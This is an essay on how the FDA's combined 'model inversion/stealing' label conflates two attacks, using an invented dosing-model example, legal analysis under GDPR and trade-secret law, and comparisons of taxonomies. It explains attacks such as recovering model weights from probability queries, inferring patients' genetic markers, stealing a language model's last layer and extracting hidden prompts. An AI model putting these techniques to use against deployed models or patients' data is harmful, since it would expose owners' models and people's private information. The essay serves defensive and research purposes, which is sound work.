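The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the joint category "model inversion/stealing". Such a category is harmless if everyone who uses it remembers that it covers two attacks. Otherwise, a company may defend against one and believe it has dealt with both. There seems to be no published case of this, so the example below is invented.

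### A constructed example

Suppose a company sells the clinic's dosing model as a medical device and lists "inversion/stealing" as a single risk. The engineers take this to mean leaks of patient data, so they train the model with differential privacy and mark the risk as closed. The noise added during training changes the weights from 2, −1 and 0.5 to 1.9, −0.8 and 0.6.

A competitor then queries the device about three invented patients.

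| Query (x1, x2) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.646 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.450 | −0.2 |

Subtracting the first log-odds from the other two gives 1.9 and −0.8, so the competitor now has the model the company sells. The noise doesn't prevent this, because it was added to the weights during training and the device adds none to its answers. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, differential privacy limits data reconstruction and membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it is meant to protect the training data, not the model.

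The engineers haven't fully dealt with inversion either, because the noise was too weak to hide the link between the genetic marker and the dose. For a patient over 65, the device returns 0.846 with the marker and 0.450 without it, so anyone who sees the result can still work out whether the patient has the marker.

Even for records in the training data, "trained with differential privacy" means little without the value of ε. Under the original definition, adding one person's record can make a given result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 1.1 times for ε = 0.1. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 data, which would allow a factor of about 330 million. Vassilev and colleagues note that these worst-case calculations often overestimate the leak, so the real one may be much smaller. They also recommend measuring it, for example by adding artificial, easily recognised records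 to the training data and checking how clearly they show up in the model's output.

Now suppose the engineers took the entry to mean theft. They limit each customer to 1,000 queries a day and embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps to prove who owns a model. The limit is useless for a model with three weights but would do more for a larger one. The 150,000 queries that Jagielski's team needed to recover 12,500 weights would take 150 days from one account, though only 15 from ten. Oliynyk and colleagues divide defences against model stealing into detection and prevention. The engineers could also watch for suspicious patterns of queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around both kinds of defence.

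Neither the query limit nor the watermark protects the patients. An attacker needs at most one query per possible value to infer a genetic marker, so at most two for the clinic's marker and three for the warfarin gene VKORC1. A limit low enough to prevent this would be too low for any doctor to work with. The watermark may help the company in a dispute with a competitor, but it doesn't change what the model reveals about a patient.

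Some measures help against both attacks. If the model returned only "high dose" or "normal dose", it would hide the scale of its weights and the markers of younger patients, but the doctor would no longer see the probability.

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) and *Digital Privacy Under Attack* (2023) both point out that a stolen copy gives the attacker white-box access, so preventing extraction can also protect the training data. Differential privacy cannot prevent the copying, but its guarantee carries over to the copy, because calculations on a model's outputs cannot weaken the protection of its training records.

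| Measure | Against copying the model | Against inferring a patient's marker | Against reconstructing a training record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | no guarantee | only if the noise also weakens the link between marker and dose | yes, depending on ε |
| Query limit | slows attacks on larger models | almost none | slows attacks that need many queries |
| Watermark | helps to prove ownership afterwards | none | none |
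| Returning labels only | makes most attacks more expensive | protects some patients | makes some attacks harder |

The FDA draft would not have corrected either mistake. It suggests specific controls for data poisoning (tampering with training data) and for evasion, but none for "model inversion/stealing". It lists differential privacy and watermarking under another heading, about attackers who use forged data to introduce overfitting or bias. An engineer looking for a control against "model inversion/stealing" could pick either one.

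The FDA recommends fuzz testing and penetration testing, but these may not reveal the gap either. In fuzz testing, testers send malformed inputs to see whether the software fails, but the competitor's three queries all described ordinary patients. The result of penetration testing depends on which attacks the testers try.

The draft mentions both intellectual property and privacy as risks of "model inversion/stealing", so a careful reader would realise that the entry needs two answers. But it also has a separate entry for "data leakage", which could lead a manufacturer to record the risk to patients there and treat the combined entry as only about theft. The label has also spread unchanged to a law firm's advice to manufacturers, Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

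### Personal data and trade secrets

The two attacks also raise different legal questions. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, describes model stealing and model inversion separately and connects only inversion with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that inversion attacks could make some models legally count as personal data.

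In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) advised the national authorities that enforce the GDPR that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that they must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take.

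The EDPB's opinion lists attacks that a company could test its model against: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion, and reconstruction. It adds that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested. The opinion lists model inversion separately from attribute inference and reconstruction but doesn't define it. A company that used the 2014 meaning of "inversion" might run one test and count it for both inversion and attribute inference. A company that followed OWASP's AI Exchange, which treats inversion and data reconstruction as synonyms, might count one test for both of those.

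The national authority that requested the opinion cited the 2018 article and OWASP as its sources on model inversion. OWASP's draft list includes the bot-detector example.

Lawyers and machine learning researchers could also misunderstand each other about "extraction". The EDPB uses the word for obtaining personal data from a model, in particular by deducing the data from the model itself with few or no queries. A researcher would probably take "model extraction" to mean using queries to obtain the model. The difference matters when a company describes its defences, because filtering a model's answers makes leaks through queries less likely but may do nothing to prevent extraction in the EDPB's sense.

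If a company cannot show that its measures work, an authority may conclude that the company has failed in its GDPR duty to demonstrate compliance. The GDPR also generally requires a company to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

A company whose model a competitor has copied would look to other laws, such as the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive. It protects secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights could qualify. But the directive generally allows people to discover a secret by studying or testing a product that they lawfully possess or that is publicly available, unless they have a legal duty not to. The customer's contract may therefore decide whether recovering the weights was lawful. This rule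 applies less clearly to querying a hosted model than to studying a device someone has bought. Breaking into a server to take the file is much more clearly unlawful.

This division has exceptions in both directions. If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone who recovers enough of the weights may also obtain that data. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. The EDPB's test for anonymity covers only the people whose data trained the model. Inferring a genetic marker of someone outside the training data therefore doesn't count under this test, although the attacker may still be processing that person's data unlawfully.

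### Searching for papers and comparing results

Title searches are an unreliable way to find work on weight recovery. A search for "model extraction" would miss *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* has neither "extraction" nor "stealing" in its title. Searching for "extraction" alone also returns papers about recovering training data rather than weights. One of these, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, is cited by the EDPB and has a title that closely resembles *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

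Searches for "model inversion" find papers on faces, users' prompts and protein design, but can miss papers that call the 2014 attack "attribute inference". Searching the full text would help, since many papers mention the competing names somewhere, but it would also return more irrelevant results.

Once a reader has found the papers, the results may not be comparable. The rates of 58 percent for the warfarin attack on VKORC1 and 26.6 percent for the recovery of prompts given to Llama-2 7B both measure "model inversion", but guessing would have been right for 36 percent of the patients and almost never for a whole prompt. Salem and colleagues describe a standard way to adjust for this:

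advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The advantage is (0.58 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.34, for the genetic variant and about 0.27 for the prompts. The two attacks now look much closer, but the numbers don't show which is worse, because one attack reveals a choice among three variants and the other reveals a complete text.

Results can differ even when researchers agree on what an attack should achieve. Salem and colleagues collected formal definitions of attacks on training data and found that small differences between versions of membership inference could substantially change the results. One difference is how researchers choose the people who were not in the training data. Suppose half of a population have identical medical records, everyone else's record is unique, and a model learns from a random sample of the population. An attacker who never looks at the model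 guesses that the common record was in the training data and that any other record was not.

If the researchers choose the comparison group from the whole population, half of it has the common record and the attacker is right 50 percent of the time. If they first exclude every record that appears in the training data, nobody in the comparison group has the common record. The attacker is then right about everyone in the comparison group and half of the training group, or 75 percent overall. The attack appears to work even though the attacker learned nothing from the model.

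### Do the names confuse practitioners?

Surveys of people who build machine learning systems have mostly measured what they know about attacks, not how they understand the names. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 practitioners, conducted between July and October 2020. Of the participants, 24 percent had never heard of inversion or any of the three other attacks in the survey. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers acknowledge that people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. General awareness could be even lower.

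The team expected names to be a problem because someone might know an attack but not its name. In a pilot study with 41 people from AI-related companies and 32 students, they therefore asked participants to describe threats in their own words. In the main survey, they put a short explanation next to each name. The explanations made the survey a better measure of awareness, but also kept it from measuring how much confusion the names alone would have caused.

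*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about several attacks, including model stealing, which it describes as harming the owner's intellectual property. Earlier researchers had distinguished "model stealing" from "model extraction" when they interviewed people at 28 organisations, but Grosse and colleagues dropped the distinction to avoid confusing participants. Their decision shows that they thought confusion was likely, but not that it would have occurred. Grosse and colleagues didn't ask about inversion, and Boenisch and colleagues didn't ask about stealing, so the two surveys can't show which attack practitioners know better.

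*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021) provides the most direct evidence of misunderstanding. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, mostly from European start-ups, and asked them to draw their systems and mark possible attacks. They report that ambiguous names sometimes confused the participants. For example, "backdoor" in machine learning usually means a hidden pattern that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose, but one participant took it to mean malicious code in a Python module.

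Other answers confused attacks through queries with ordinary break-ins. When asked about membership inference, which needs only a model's answers, one participant said that it would require someone to log in to the company's computer. The researchers labelled seven of the participants' remarks as code breaches, and six of those also as model stealing. These participants may have seen no difference between theft by break-in and theft by query, or they may have cared more about losing the model than about how it happened.

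None of the three studies measured harm caused by the terminology. The participant who misunderstood "backdoor" might have chosen the wrong defence, but that is one person and a different term. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half of a group of device engineers a single risk entry for "inversion/stealing" and the other half two separate entries, then comparing how many in each half chose controls against both attacks.

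### Would a new taxonomy help?

Wu and colleagues, who catalogued many of the conflicting names for attacks on training data, proposed a classification called 3MP with four classes: membership inference, model extraction, model inversion and property inference. It treats attribute inference and data reconstruction as kinds of model inversion, because in both, information flows from the model to its training data. Attribute inference covers structured data, such as tables, and reconstruction covers unstructured data, such as images.

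A useful classification should at least have a clear place for two attacks on language models, one that recovers the last layer of OpenAI's models and one that recovers a hidden prompt from a model's probabilities. In 3MP, the first is model extraction, which Wu and colleagues define as extracting a model's parameters, abilities, structure or other information. The same label would cover a copy trained on the model's answers, so a reader can't tell from it whether the attacker obtained any weights. The second has no clear place in 3MP, because model inversion there concerns training data, which usually doesn't include the prompt.

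Dividing inversion by type of data also gives some attacks a misleading name. When a hospital's update in federated learning reveals a patient's age, weight and correct dose, the attacker has reconstructed a complete record, but under 3MP the attack would be attribute inference because the record is a row in a table. The amount an attacker recovers is a better basis for the distinction than the format of the data.

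Salem and colleagues take a more mathematical approach, which they borrow from cryptography. They define each attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who trains the model and keeps a secret. For attribute inference, the game goes roughly as follows:

1. The challenger draws records from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger chooses a target record and gives the attacker the model and part of that record.
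3. The attacker guesses the missing part and wins if the guess is correct.

This lets researchers state exactly where two definitions differ. Salem and colleagues write that researchers first formalised attribute inference "confusingly" under the name "model inversion". They adopt a later definition that separates the two by changing only the second step, which takes the target from the training data in attribute inference and from the general population in model inversion. By these definitions, the warfarin attack was attribute inference when it targeted patients in the training data and model inversion when it targeted other patients. The distinction is precise, but it gives "model inversion" yet another meaning.

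Games can also show whether one defence covers several risks. Salem and colleagues define games for five risks: membership inference, attribute inference, property inference, data reconstruction, and distinguishing between two datasets that differ in one record, which is the basis of differential privacy. For each pair, they either prove that protection against one implies protection against the other or show that it doesn't in general.

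The five games cover neither of the two attacks on language models, because all five are about training data. Salem and colleagues treat model stealing only as a way to get better access for another attack. But researchers could write new games in the same style. In a game for stealing the last layer, the challenger would hold a weight matrix W and answer queries, and the attacker would win by returning a matrix close to W·G for some invertible matrix G. In a game for recovering prompts, the attacker would receive a list of probabilities and win by returning the prompt word for word. Accepting any prompt that leads to a similar answer would make this a different, easier game. Such definitions suit research papers, but few device manufacturers would want them in a list of risks.

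Vassilev and colleagues give each attack in the NIST taxonomy a code, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction and NISTAML.032 for data reconstruction. A code is easy to search for, has no everyday meaning to mislead a reader, and doesn't need to change if researchers later prefer another name.

But a code is unclear if its category is unclear. Vassilev and colleagues discuss model inversion and attribute inference under NISTAML.032, even though they write there that inversion cannot directly reconstruct training data. Their index lists NISTAML.031 and NISTAML.032 under predictive AI, which includes models like the clinic's, but not under generative AI, which includes chatbots. They describe the last-layer attack on language models under NISTAML.038, which the index calls "data extraction". A researcher could therefore reasonably label this attack NISTAML.031 or NISTAML.038.

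Prompts are easier to classify because NISTAML.035 stands for "prompt extraction". The code identifies what an attacker obtains but not how. Vassilev and colleagues report that a few fixed requests, such as asking a chatbot to repeat the conversation, extracted more than 60 percent of prompts in some tests. An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt from probabilities, and instructing the chatbot never to repeat its prompt wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

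### Describing an attack in one sentence

The simplest remedy doesn't require agreement on any of the names. Authors could describe each attack in a sentence with three parts:

The attacker recovered [what], [how completely], from [what access].

For the two language-model attacks, this gives:

- The attackers recovered the last-layer weights of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to an unknown invertible matrix, from log probabilities and token biases in the public interface.
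- The attackers recovered hidden prompts given to Llama-2 7B, 26.6 percent of them exactly, from the model's complete list of next-token probabilities.

The first sentence shows that the attackers obtained weights from only one layer, and not in their original form. The second shows that they obtained neither weights nor training data. The form also works for attacks that have little in common apart from their names.

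| What the attacker recovered | How completely | From what access |
|---|---|---|
| VKORC1 variants of warfarin patients | correct for up to 58 percent, against 36 percent by guessing | the dosing model, each patient's dose and other details |
| Typical faces of people in a recognition model | workers matched the clearest ones correctly 75 percent of the time | the model's weights and each person's name |
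| The behaviour of a house-number classifier | same label on 97.61 percent of test pictures | 4,000 queries and the training pictures without labels |

When an attack reveals personal data, the first part should also state whose data it is and whether those people were in the training set. The second part should include a baseline if guessing would often succeed.

A sentence is harder to search for than a name, so authors would still need "model extraction" or "model inversion" in their titles or keywords, and perhaps a NIST code. Nobody appears to have tested whether such sentences prevent mistakes, but they cost very little to write. The company in the constructed example could replace its single entry with two:

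- A customer could recover all three weights of the dosing model, exactly apart from rounding, from three queries that return probabilities.
- Someone who sees a patient's result could infer the patient's genetic marker, with certainty if they know the patient's age group, from two queries, whether or not the patient was in the training data.

Differential privacy would not close the first entry, and a watermark would not close the second.
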